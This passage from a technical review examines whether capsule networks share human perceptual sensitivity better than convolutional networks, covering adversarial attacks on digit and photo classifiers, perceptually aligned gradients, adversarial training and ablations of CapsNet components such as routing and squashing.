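Selection may also explain why the black-box images looked more like their targets than the white-box ones did. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker without access to the network's parameters has to change the digit to avoid detection. But a black-box image also has to fool a network it was not computed on, and only 28.7% of the PGD images and 37.0% of the CC-PGD images did. Patterns that exploit one network's weights tend to fail on another, whereas an image that really shows the target digit should fool both. The black-box set would then contain a larger share of images whose digit had really changed, even if the attacker produced them no more often.

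### Differences in attack and training

The attacks on the two networks also differed. The capsule sets mixed PGD with CC-PGD, while the convolutional sets contained only PGD. Unlike PGD, CC-PGD pulls the image towards a drawing of the target class. The detectors caught most of the PGD images, so most of the capsule images probably came from CC-PGD, unless the researchers balanced the two. Separate figures for PGD would show how often attacked images for the capsule network resemble their target class without that pull.

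The convolutional network that Qin and colleagues used shared the capsule network's earlier layers but had a convolutional layer in place of the capsule layer. It had no reconstruction network, so they could not have run CC-PGD on it, and it also lacked the reconstruction and cycle-consistency losses. Both losses affect the filters that the lower layers learn, and either could make a network's features more human-like without capsules.

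The earlier study was better controlled in this respect, because Qin and colleagues gave both of its convolutional networks a reconstruction network. Their impression was that attacks on those networks rarely produced zeros, but no one has checked this with the second study's labelling method.

### One routing iteration

The architecture tables for both datasets list one iteration of dynamic routing. If the routing scores start at zero, as in the 2017 design, every vote has the same weight (1/25 for 25 output capsules), and the capsule layer is only a fixed linear map followed by squashing.

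Dynamic routing therefore probably didn't affect the labelling result. If the last layer did, the cause must be something other than routing, such as the use of vector lengths as class scores, the squashing function or the margin loss.

The rest of the network is also closer to a standard convolutional network than CapsNet was. It has six convolutional layers and two rounds of average pooling, which replaces each small block of a feature map with its mean, although capsule researchers have objected to pooling. The capsule layer then receives 16 vectors of 512 entries each. In the SVHN version, two rounds of pooling would shrink a 32 × 32 image to 8 × 8, and 128 feature maps of that size hold 8,192 values, which equals 16 × 512. Each input capsule therefore seems to collect eight feature maps over the whole image. CapsNet instead had 1,152 small capsules that each described one place in the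 image, and the idea of parts voting for a whole depends on such capsules.

### Photographs

Qin and colleagues did not ask people to label attacked CIFAR-10 images. They show one deflected attack that they selected for each class, using a bound of 25/255, about three times the 8/255 in their main experiments on that dataset. These pictures have visible features of the target class. But Qin writes that attacks on the CIFAR-10 network in general "do not reliably resemble the target class", although they are much harder to identify than clean images.

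When people can no longer identify an attacked image, the perturbation has destroyed what they use to recognise the original object without supplying what they would need to recognise the target. The network still assigns the image to the target class, so the image is neither a deflected attack nor a typical adversarial example. For photographs, the researchers' own description is therefore evidence against the network and people being sensitive to the same features. The results may differ from those on SVHN because a few strokes can turn one digit into another, while turning a frog into a ship means changing its outline, colours and surroundings.

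### Controls that would isolate the architecture

The two networks in the labelling study differ in at least five ways, but the claim is about only the last, their architecture.

| | Capsule network | Convolutional network | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images shown | successful and undetected attacks | all successful attacks | label all successful attacks on both, then apply the same detectors to both |
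| Attack | PGD and CC-PGD | PGD | run both attacks on both networks and report them separately |
| Reconstruction network | yes | no | give the convolutional network one with the same mask and background units |
| Cycle-consistency loss | yes | no | train both with it |
| Last layer | capsules | convolution | keep this difference |

CNN+CR from the earlier study would be a good starting point, because its units already form one group per class. It would need background groups, the new loss and the three detectors, and its clean accuracy should match the capsule network's. If people gave its undetected attacks the target label about as often as they did the capsule network's, reconstruction and detection would explain the result. A large gap would suggest that the capsule layer matters, and repeating the test with three routing iterations would show whether routing adds anything. An adversarially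 trained convolutional network would be another useful baseline, since attacks on such networks can also produce changes that people recognise.

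## Adversarial gradients and the data manifold

An attack changes an image by following the gradient of the network's loss, so the gradient is more direct evidence of what the network responds to than the finished image. Frosst and colleagues used their reconstructive attack to change ten random SVHN images until the network classified each one as "0". Several of the results looked like zeros. The researchers took this to imply that "the gradient is aligned with the true data manifold", but they did not measure the alignment.

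A network whose gradient aligned with the data manifold would share a form of sensitivity with people, because the changes that most affected the network would turn one natural image into another. Other researchers have defined this alignment, measured it and tested its effects on people, mostly using convolutional networks, which can acquire it through training.

### Directions along the manifold and off it

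An image with d pixel values is a point in a d-dimensional space, where d is 3,072 for SVHN. Most points in that space look like coloured noise. Natural images vary in far fewer independent ways, such as the slant of a digit or the colour of the wall behind it, so they lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. The tangent directions at an image are the small changes that keep it on the surface, and together they form the tangent space. Slanting an MNIST digit slightly more is a tangent direction, but brightening one corner pixel is not, because the corners are black in nearly all the data.

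Let f(x) be the score that a network gives a class, and ∇f(x) its gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. If P is the matrix that projects any direction onto the tangent space at x, and I is the identity matrix, then

∇f(x) = P∇f(x) + (I − P)∇f(x).

P∇f(x) is the part along the manifold and (I − P)∇f(x) is the part off it. The parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to that of the whole gradient. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, measure alignment by the off-manifold share,

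ρ = ‖(I − P)∇f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖².

A gradient with ρ = 0 lies entirely in the tangent space, and one with ρ = 1 points straight off the manifold.

Suppose an image has only two values, x₁ and x₂. One class is at (−1, 0), the other is at (1, 0), and the data manifold is the line x₂ = 0 that joins them. A classifier chooses the left class if f is negative and the right class if f is positive. Both f = x₁ + 10x₂ and f = x₁ give the two images scores of −1 and 1, so both classify them perfectly.

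The gradient of x₁ + 10x₂ is (1, 10). Its component along the data line is (1, 0) and its component perpendicular to the line is (0, 10), so ρ = 100/101 ≈ 0.99. Starting from (−1, 0), the shortest step to the boundary f = 0 has length 1/√101 ≈ 0.1 and ends at about (−0.99, 0.10), so the image moves almost perpendicular to the data line. For f = x₁, the gradient is (1, 0) and ρ is 0. The shortest step to the boundary then has length 1 and ends at (0, 0), halfway between the classes.

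If the attacker continues until the score is 1, the same as for the real member of the right class, the step doubles in length. With x₁ + 10x₂, the attack ends at about (−0.98, 0.20), which still looks like the left class. With x₁, it ends at (1, 0), so the attack has to turn the input into the real member of the right class.

Ordinary training does not favour either classifier. Since x₂ is 0 in all the data, its weight does not affect the training loss, so if the weight starts at 10, it stays at 10.

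Srinivas and colleagues prove that alignment is equivalent to a kind of robustness. If random noise with variance σ² is added to both values, the mean squared change in x₁ + 10x₂ is 101σ², of which 100σ² comes from x₂. The off-manifold share of the response to noise is therefore 100/101, which equals the off-manifold share of the gradient. These shares are equal for any smooth classifier when the noise is very small. With more noise, the result also depends on how strongly the manifold curves.

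### What the attacked house numbers reveal about the gradient

The zeros are weak evidence of alignment because the second update of the reconstructive attack can move the image towards a drawing of a zero. This update could produce zeros even if the gradient of the classification loss pointed almost entirely off the manifold.

The attack also uses only the sign of each gradient value. A gradient of (1, 0.1) is almost parallel to the data line (ρ ≈ 0.01), but its sign is (1, 1), for which ρ is 0.5. The images show the result of 100 steps, each with its own gradient. A path can leave the manifold and return to it, so we cannot infer the direction of each step from a natural-looking result.

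A classifier's gradient could align perfectly with the data manifold and still point to changes that are irrelevant to the class. In an SVHN photograph, for example, changing a neighbouring digit from a 3 to an 8 keeps the image natural but should not affect the classifier's answer for the middle digit. Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish the signal, which is the part of the image that is informative about the class, from the distractor, which is independent of the class. They prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier lies on the signal manifold and so excludes the distractor. MNIST has no distractor in this sense because the background is blank and the whole digit is relevant.

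### Adversarial training

Adversarial training penalizes large off-manifold weights. In each round, a program uses the current network to attack the training images, then adjusts the parameters so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly. In the two-class example, an attacker allowed to move each image by up to 0.5 can turn (−1, 0) into (−1, 0.5). The classifier x₁ + 10x₂ gives this point a score of 4 and chooses the wrong class, so training lowers the weight on x₂. The classifier x₁ is still correct after any move of up to 0.5.

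In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared convolutional networks with and without adversarial training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad animal classes. They displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, only clipping and rescaling the values. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other features that people notice.

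They then ran PGD, mostly allowing much larger changes than in training so that the changes would be visible. For the standard networks, the attacked images looked like noisy copies of the originals. For the adversarially trained networks, they often looked like members of another class, and gradually blending an original into one of these images gave plausible intermediate pictures. Researchers call gradients that have this effect perceptually aligned.

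These attacks had no reconstruction term, so they are better evidence about the classifier's own gradient than the zeros from the reconstructive attack. But Tsipras and colleagues also judged the images by eye and call the experiments exploratory.

They attribute the effect to training the network to ignore small perturbations. People ignore these too, so the network should rely more on the features people use. This works only if the perturbations leave people's answers unchanged. On MNIST they trained with a bound of 0.3, but Tramèr and colleagues found that, for some digits, changes within this bound can make people see a different digit. Adversarial training can therefore make a network's sensitivity more like people's for most changes, while making it ignore some that people notice.

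It can also reduce accuracy on clean images. Tsipras and colleagues show why with an artificial task in which the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Many weak features each have a variance of 1 and a mean slightly on the side of the label. If there are 900 of them, each with a mean of 0.1y, their average has a standard deviation of 1/30. The mean of that average is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

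An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.2 moves their mean from 0.1y to −0.1y, and the accuracy of the classifier that relies on them drops to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature, whose value is always +1 or −1, stays at 95% under the same attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that on this task, any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on clean data has at most 19% accuracy under attack. Ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on the weak features because they are more accurate, while adversarial training produces one that relies on the strong feature.

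### Predictive features that people do not notice

In the two-class example, x₂ carries no information and the classifier's dependence on it is an accident of training, but in Tsipras and colleagues' task, the fragile features are the most informative. Ilyas and colleagues found evidence that real photographs contain such features by training networks on images with apparently wrong labels. On the restricted ImageNet, a network trained on images whose visible content pointed to the wrong class still classified 64.4% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 96.6% after normal training. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10.

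They also tried to remove these features from the data. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they recorded the activity in the penultimate layer of an adversarially trained network. They took another training image at random and changed its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity. The resulting images should contain only the features that the adversarially trained network uses. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way had good accuracy and considerable robustness on the original test images. When they took the activity from a standard network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture.

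Whether a network relies on non-robust features thus depends heavily on its training data and procedure. The same method could test the capsule claim. If a capsule network trained on the apparently mislabelled images did well on ordinary ones, that would show that it, like convolutional networks, can learn from patterns people do not see.

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple case in which a useful feature makes the gradient hard to interpret. Suppose two classes are normally distributed around (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with variance 1 in x₁ and 0.01 in x₂. The best classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. The weights are 1/1 = 1 and 0.1/0.01 = 10, which gives x₁ + 10x₂ again. This classifier is right 92% of the time, compared with 84% for x₁ alone. But its gradient is 79° from the line between the class means, and shifting x₂ by 0.2 moves one class's average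 x₂ to the other's.

In their analysis, adversarial training replaces each variance σ² with a larger value,

σᵣ² = σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where λ falls as the attacker gets stronger. With λ = 10, the variances 1 and 0.01 become about 1.19 and 0.14, and the classifier becomes proportional to x₁ + 0.87x₂. The angle between its gradient and the line joining the means shrinks to 35°, and its accuracy falls from 92% to 86%. The network has given up some real information in exchange for a gradient that points more nearly from one class to the other.

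A gradient of (1, 10) can therefore come from a useless feature or a very useful one, and the gradient alone does not distinguish them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether the predictive features people miss are real aspects of the world or artefacts. If they are real, a network that uses them disagrees with people partly because it detects features they miss. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different origin for adversarial examples in its title. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has units, so the features interfere with each other.

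### Alignment without adversarial examples in training

Networks can also acquire perceptually aligned gradients without training on adversarial examples. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, used randomised smoothing, which averages a network's scores over many noisy copies of an image:

f̂(x) = E[f(x + noise)].

They trained the underlying network, a ResNet-50, on ImageNet photographs with added noise. This has a similar effect to adversarial training in the two-class example. Noise makes x₂ vary in the training data independently of the class, so a large weight on x₂ becomes harmful.

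They changed photographs to raise the score of a chosen class, limiting each change to a Euclidean length of 40. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet input, this is about 0.10 per value, close to the 25/255 that Qin and colleagues allowed on SVHN. The results resembled the target class for both the smoothed network and an adversarially trained one, but not for a standard network. With more noise in the smoothing, the attack tended to produce one coherent object rather than parts scattered across the picture. The method could also create pictures from random starting points, though these often lacked overall coherence. A picture of a solar dish, for instance, contained several overlapping dishes.

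Kaur and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) gives a mathematical reason for their result by deriving a form of gradient alignment from the loss used in randomised smoothing.

Srinivas and colleagues offer a more general explanation. Several methods of robust training penalise sensitivity equally in every direction, for example by adding the squared length of the gradient to the loss. Reducing the part of the gradient along the manifold makes the classes harder to tell apart, but reducing the part off the manifold does not. In the two-class example, x₁ + 10x₂ and x₁ both classify the data perfectly, but the squared gradient length is 101 for the first and 1 for the second. The penalty therefore removes the off-manifold part first.

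They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it. They added random noise along the estimated manifold or off it and measured how much the classifier's output changed. Standard networks were more sensitive to noise off the manifold. As the researchers strengthened the robust training, this sensitivity fell while sensitivity along the manifold stayed about the same. With even stronger training, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply.

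To measure perceptual alignment, they compared each network's gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, would change the image to make it more typical. The similarity was greatest at intermediate levels of robustness, where networks were accurate and insensitive to off-manifold noise. They calculated similarity from the activity of another network, AlexNet. Its scores generally match people's judgements of similarity well, but no one in this experiment rated the gradients.

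The same procedure could directly test Frosst and colleagues' inference. One could train an autoencoder on SVHN to estimate the tangent space, then compute ρ for CapsNet, CNN+CR and CNN+R. Computing ρ separately for the classification loss and the reconstruction error would show which of them produces the zeros.

Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that a gradient is perceptually aligned if and only if it lies on the signal manifold. This conflicts with the case that Ilyas and colleagues analysed, in which x₁ and x₂ are both informative and the data fill the whole plane, so the gradient (1, 10) lies on the signal manifold and ρ is 0. If x₂ stands for a pattern that people cannot see, they will not recognise a change along that gradient as a change of class. The hypothesis holds only if people perceive whatever is predictive, and the apparently mislabelled training sets suggest that they do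 not.

### Robustness from training for aligned gradients

If aligned gradients and robustness are linked, training for alignment should make a network robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested this in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* They added a term to the training loss that compares the network's gradient for each class with a target direction, and they did not train on attacked images.

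The simplest target points from the training image to an arbitrary image of the class in question. In the two-class example, the target for moving from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) is (2, 0), and matching it would remove the weight on x₂. A more refined target, from a diffusion model, is the difference between the direction that makes an image more typical of a class and the direction that makes it more typical of images in general.

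The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attacks come from AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Training | Clean images | Attacked, ℓ2 bound of 0.5 | Attacked, max-norm bound of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
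| Adversarial, max norm | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

Even the crude target raised accuracy under the ℓ2 attack from zero to 46.6%. Giving the gradient term more weight made the gradients look more meaningful and the networks more robust. The effect also occurs in a non-convolutional network, the vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Its accuracy under the ℓ2 attack was 61.0% with the diffusion targets, compared with 43.0% with ℓ2 adversarial training.

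Alignment had a drawback here too, as ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell by about 15 points. The target from a single image also shows that "perceptual" alignment may involve very little, since it gives only the direction to another example in pixel space and contains no information about how people see.

Ganz and colleagues' result gives a rough check on the capsule claim. If aligned gradients make a network robust, CapsNet should resist plain PGD, yet untargeted PGD changed its classification of 99% of the images in both MNIST and SVHN. The check is rough because Qin and colleagues used larger perturbation bounds, so some of the images may really have changed class.

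### Classifying digits with a generative model of each class

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) built a classifier that learns a separate distribution of images for each digit. It classifies an image through analysis by synthesis, measuring how well each digit's distribution can account for the image.

This approach can remove the off-manifold weight without any adversarial training. In the two-class example, let each class have a normal distribution around its own point, with the same variance σ² in both directions. The log of the ratio between the probabilities that the right and left classes give an image is

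[(x₁ + 1)² + x₂² − (x₁ − 1)² − x₂²] / (2σ²) = 2x₁/σ².

The terms in x₂ cancel because an unusual value of x₂ is equally improbable under both classes. The remaining expression is proportional to x₁, so it is the classifier with the aligned gradient.

Schott and colleagues attacked their model with several methods, including one designed for its structure, and reported state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST. Most of the adversarial examples had moved far towards the point where people would find the digit ambiguous. In their view, no earlier neural network for MNIST had adversarial perturbations that were both large and meaningful to people.

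The generative classifier chooses a class based on how well each one explains the image, whereas CapsNet picks one before it reconstructs the image. Frosst and colleagues compare the computation the two methods require and note that theirs adds none to classification.

### Testing the gradients on people

Most of these studies relied on pictures that the researchers inspected themselves. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, points out that claims of alignment between robust networks and people rest mostly on visualisations, and calls for more rigorous tests. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran such a test with 119 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

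The researchers used four versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training. One had standard training, and the others had adversarial training with ℓ2 bounds of 1, 3 and 10. They used PGD on each network to change photographs of nine kinds of animal, either to make the network answer wrongly or to make it choose a particular other animal. Participants saw each picture for 0.2 seconds and picked one of the nine categories. Random changes with a length of up to 30 do not affect people's answers, so the researchers concentrated on that range. For comparison, two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130.

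With changes of length 30 (about 20/255 per value if spread evenly) computed on the network trained with a bound of 3, people chose something other than the original category in about 90% of trials. When the attack had a target, they chose that target in 60% of trials, compared with about 11% for guessing. Changes of the same length from the standard network hardly affected people's answers and had no targeted effect. Blending in a photograph of the target animal had no targeted effect either.

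The 60% rate of choosing the target is stronger evidence than the 90% error rate, because people can also answer wrongly when a picture has become unrecognisable. For people to choose the target, the change has to add features they recognise. The effect was nearly as large on photographs from the internet, where people chose the target 55% of the time. Varying the viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

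This is much better evidence for shared sensitivity than the study in which people labelled attacked images of house numbers. No detector selected the pictures, and the networks had the same architecture, so the difference in people's answers must come from training. A convolutional network can therefore have the property that Qin and colleagues attributed to capsules, on photographs of animals as well as on digits.

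The match was incomplete, because people typically needed a change about twice as large as another robust network of the same type did to give wrong answers at the same rate. Compared with training at a bound of 3, a bound of 1 gave a weaker match and a bound of 10 was slightly less effective. Gaziv and colleagues tested only ResNet-50, and they do not claim that people acquire their robustness through adversarial training. The experiment also tests only whether people are sensitive to changes that affect the network, so it does not show whether the network responds to everything that people notice.

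### Adversarial examples on the manifold

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) shows that whether an image is on the data manifold is a separate question from whether it is adversarial. Frosst and colleagues treated being on the manifold as a sign that an image was no longer adversarial. Stutz and colleagues created a dataset called FONTS by shifting, slanting, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. Because they knew exactly how the images were made, they also knew the manifold.

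They first attacked ordinary convolutional networks with a max-norm bound of 0.3, then searched the manifold for the image nearest to each attacked one. This was almost always the original image, so the attacks had left the manifold nearly at right angles, as the step from (−1, 0) to (−0.99, 0.10) does. They found the same on EMNIST, a large set of handwritten characters, where they had to estimate the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours. These results support the idea that the gradients of standard networks point mostly off the manifold.

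They then attacked the networks without leaving the manifold. They changed the numbers from which a generator produces an image, such as the slant of a letter in FONTS, rather than the pixels themselves. For real datasets, they trained a separate generator for each class, so that an "8" would remain an "8" while its details changed. These attacks were harder, but they succeeded. Removing the tail of an "8" or the collar of a pullover could change the network's answer. Because the generators were imperfect, some of the images were off the true manifold, but this does not affect FONTS.

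Stutz and colleagues regard such cases as ordinary errors on unusual but natural images, and report that training on them improves accuracy. The network and people still disagree in these cases, so an aligned gradient does not guarantee shared sensitivity. The classifier f = x₁ + 0.9 shows this in the two-class example. It classifies both images correctly and its gradient is (1, 0), so ρ is 0. But a step of 0.1 from (−1, 0) reaches the boundary at (−0.9, 0), which is on the data line and much closer to the left class than to the right.

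The distance to the boundary therefore matters as well as the direction. Interpreting the SVHN attack would require checking whether the network changed its answer while the digit was still clearly a 5 or only when it had nearly become a zero. The final images do not show this, because the attack may have continued long after the answer changed.

### What a readable gradient can leave out

A gradient describes only how the score responds to very small changes, and that can differ from what the score depends on. Let s measure how clearly an image shows the strokes of a digit, let n measure a faint pattern that people cannot see, and let the score be

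f = min(1, n) + 0.01s.

For an image with a faint pattern of strength n = 3 and strokes of strength s = 5, the score is 1.05. A small change in n has no effect because min(1, n) stays at 1, so the gradient shows only the strokes and looks sensible. But removing the strokes lowers the score only to 1, while removing the faint pattern lowers it to 0.05.

Methods that process gradients to make them easier to read can also mislead. Srinivas and colleagues cite earlier work in which some of these methods produced striking pictures that did not depend on the network's behaviour. Ilyas and colleagues similarly object to techniques that force an explanation to look natural, because these hide part of what a network uses if it relies on non-robust features. They argue that no explanation of such a network can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network, so the training itself has to change.

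These objections apply less to Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, which measured people's answers rather than how a gradient looked. But the network could still depend on a pattern like n that the attack did not change. To find it, researchers would have to remove what people recognise and check whether the score stays high. Peer and colleagues found a result of this kind when scattered bright pixels strongly activated their class capsules. A network could respond this way even if its gradients looked like convincing zeros.

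## Which parts of a capsule network make the difference

Qin and colleagues compared whole networks, so their results cannot show which part of CapsNet makes it behave differently under attack. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu and colleagues varied the transformation matrices, dynamic routing, the squashing function, the margin loss and the class-conditional reconstruction one at a time. They measured the effect on three strengths that Sabour and colleagues had reported for CapsNet in 2017: recognising digits after a change of position or shape, separating overlapping digits, and representing properties that people can name.

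### Shifted, slanted and resized digits

People still read a 4 as a 4 when someone slants it a little, so a network that changes its answer is sensitive to something that doesn't affect people's reading. The usual test is AffNIST, a set of MNIST digits placed on a 40 × 40 pixel background and altered by affine changes (ones that keep straight lines straight). These include rotations of up to 20 degrees, slants of up to 45 degrees, shifts of up to eight pixels, and scaling by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. Researchers train the networks only on ordinary MNIST digits, placed at random positions on the larger background. Gu and colleagues stopped training each network when it classified about 99.2% of ordinary test digits correctly, so differences on AffNIST do not come from differences in ordinary accuracy.

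| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on AffNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Original convolutional baseline | 35.4 million | 66% |
| CapsNet | 13.5 million | 79% |
| CapsNet without routing | 13.5 million | 81.81% |
| CapsNet with shared matrices | 7.5 million | 89.03% |
| CapsNet with shared matrices, without routing | 7.5 million | 93.21% |
| Convolutional network with global average pooling | 5.3 million | 94.11% |

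Sabour and colleagues reported the 66% and 79% as an advantage of capsules. The network in the last row is CapsNet without any of its five special components. It consists of CapsNet's two convolutional layers, a step that replaces each feature map with its mean, and an ordinary output layer, and it scores 15 points higher than CapsNet.

The largest gain within the capsule networks comes from sharing the transformation matrices, which Gu and Tresp (2019) tested for this purpose in *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations*. In the original design, each primary capsule always receives the same patch of the image and has its own matrix for each class. If rotating a digit moves a corner into a patch where no such corner appeared during training, the matrix for that patch has not learned to convert it into a useful vote. With sharing, all primary capsules use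 the same matrix for a class, so it learns from every part of the digit at every position.

Sharing also changes what the layer can represent. Without routing, all votes have the same weight c, and with one matrix Wⱼ per class the sum of votes becomes

sⱼ = Σᵢ c Wⱼ uᵢ = c Wⱼ Σᵢ uᵢ.

The result depends only on the sum of the primary capsules' outputs. Swapping the outputs of two capsules would leave the sum unchanged, so the class layer receives no information about where each part was. Gu and colleagues point out that this is global average pooling, and capsule researchers wanted to avoid pooling because it discards positions. The network can still use the arrangement of strokes within the patch each primary capsule covers. After two rounds of 9 × 9 filters, this patch is 17 × 17 pixels, which covers most of a digit.

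The gain on AffNIST therefore comes from ignoring position over a larger area rather than representing it better. A face with shuffled parts could fool the same network more easily. A high score on AffNIST is evidence that a network tolerates some changes that people tolerate, but not that it recognises a digit by the arrangement of its parts.

Gu and colleagues attribute CapsNet's original lead over the convolutional baseline to filter size, because CapsNet used 9 × 9 filters and the baseline 5 × 5. Their measurements only partly support this. With 3 × 3 filters in both networks, the baseline leads by about three points. With 5 × 5 filters, CapsNet leads by 70.34% to 66.08%, and with 7 × 7 filters, by 75.82% to 66.76%. Going from 5 × 5 to 7 × 7 helps CapsNet a great deal but hardly helps the baseline, so filter size alone does not explain the lead.

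### Overlapping digits

For the second test, Gu and colleagues used MultiMNIST, in which each image contains two overlapping digits from different classes. The network has to give its two highest scores to the correct classes. People can often identify both digits by following the strokes of each, and Sabour and colleagues argued that routing lets CapsNet separate the digits in a similar way.

The table shows the effect of each component on both tasks. The starting point is the simplified capsule network with shared matrices and no routing (93.55%) for AffNIST, and the full CapsNet (93.26%) for overlapping digits. These figures differ slightly from those above because the networks were trained without early stopping.

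| Component | AffNIST | Overlapping digits |
|---|---|---|
| Routing: with / without | 90.07 / 93.55 | 93.26 / 90.07 |
| Matrices: separate / shared | 80.49 / 93.55 | 93.26 / 86.44 |
| Squashing: with / without | 93.55 / 80.42 | 93.26 / 87.24 |
| Reconstruction: class-conditional / unconditional / none | 93.55 / 95.09 / 93.49 | 93.26 / 93.19 / 90.17 |
| Loss: margin / cross-entropy | 93.55 / 94.67 | 93.26 / 91.19 |

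Routing and separate matrices lower accuracy on AffNIST and raise it on overlapping digits, probably for the same reason. A separate matrix for each position preserves information about where a stroke is, which helps the network tell two overlapping digits apart but ties what it has learned to particular positions. Reconstruction adds about three points on overlapping digits, whether or not it depends on the class. The small effects of reconstruction and the loss function on AffNIST are hard to interpret, because accuracy varied by about 1.5 points between training runs of the starting network.

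Squashing may help mainly because the rest of the capsule design needs it. Removing it also lowers accuracy on ordinary digits, from 99.29% to 97.93%. Gu and colleagues explain that the margin loss requires vector lengths near 0 or 1, which are hard to produce without squashing. The small convolutional network with global average pooling has no squashing and still does slightly better on AffNIST.

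CapsNet does not have the best result on overlapping digits either. A convolutional network with large filters and fully connected layers reached 97.11%, compared with CapsNet's best of 95.18%. It was ahead with every amount of training data that Gu and colleagues tried, from one to 1,000 times the size of MNIST. In their supplement, Gu and colleagues also varied the filter size on one of the smaller training sets:

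| Filter size | CapsNet | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 76.01% | 85.23% |
| 5 × 5 | 78.92% | 85.78% |
| 7 × 7 | 79.65% | 85.77% |
| 9 × 9 | 80.22% | 85.19% |
| 11 × 11 | 81.97% | 85.34% |

The convolutional network has about three times as many parameters with 3 × 3 filters. The two networks are close in size with 11 × 11 filters, but the convolutional network still leads by 3.4 points.

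No convolutional network does best on both tests. The network that averages each feature map does best on AffNIST but is much worse than CapsNet at separating overlapping digits, because averaging mixes the two digits together. People do both tasks with the same visual system. On this evidence, neither design combines the two abilities well.

### What routing adds

Routing is the most distinctive part of CapsNet, and several studies have found that it matters little. Gu and Tresp argue that training can build its effect into the matrices. If the routing weights cᵢⱼ were the same for every image, then

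sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ uᵢ = Σᵢ W'ᵢⱼ uᵢ, with W'ᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ,

and a network with the matrices W'ᵢⱼ and no routing would give identical results. In an experiment, they fixed all the weights at the same value and trained the network. The votes for the correct class still came to agree with each other during training, and agreement for the wrong classes fell, as in a network with routing.

The algebra has a gap, because routing computes new weights for each image, which a fixed matrix cannot reproduce. The gap matters less if the weights vary little between images. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023) reports that routing was "almost static" in the middle layers of capsule networks with four routing layers, trained on AffNIST. Once a capsule was active, the destination of its output was mostly fixed. Routing varied even less on CIFAR-10. These results undermine the idea that routing builds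 a new tree of parts and wholes for each image, but they strengthen Gu and Tresp's argument.

*Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm* (2019) describes a more direct test. The researchers trained networks with routing, then replaced the routing weights with equal or random ones, and the networks still worked well. In most cases, the class that routing favoured already had the largest activation before routing began.

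However, an ablation in *Neural Network Encapsulation* (2018) found that a capsule network's error on CIFAR-10 fell from 14.79% with one iteration, which amounts to no routing, to 14.28% with three and 14.25% with four. Together with the three points on overlapping digits, this suggests that routing can help a network fit its task. But the gain on CIFAR-10 is only half a point, and nothing in these results connects routing to the features people use. In the 2020 study where people labelled images of house numbers produced by attacks on capsule networks, those networks also had only one routing iteration.

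### Naming the pose parameters

The third test concerns the entries of a capsule's vector, the part of the design that seems closest to human perception. Sabour and colleagues had found that changing one entry for a digit capsule could alter the width or slant of the reconstructed digit. If each entry stands for a property that people can name, the network represents digits somewhat as people do.

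Gu and colleagues repeated this perturbation test on CapsNet and three convolutional networks. Two of the convolutional networks closely resemble Qin and colleagues' controls, CNN+CR and CNN+R. The third adds the squashing function to CNN+CR and uses the length of each group's vector as its class score.

Changing an entry by up to 0.2 visibly altered CapsNet's reconstructions but hardly affected those of the convolutional networks. This comparison is unfair because squashing keeps every entry of a capsule's vector between −1 and 1, while an ordinary unit can have much larger values. Gu and colleagues therefore widened the range to ±8 for the convolutional networks. The reconstructions from CNN+R still did not respond meaningfully to single entries, but those from CNN+CR did, and squashing strengthened the response. So the mask and the squashing function are enough to produce changes that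 people can name. *Interpretable Graph Capsule Networks for Object Recognition* (2020) supports this with a network that replaces routing with a form of graph pooling. Single entries in that network controlled the thickness of a 7, the size of a bag and the height of a boot.

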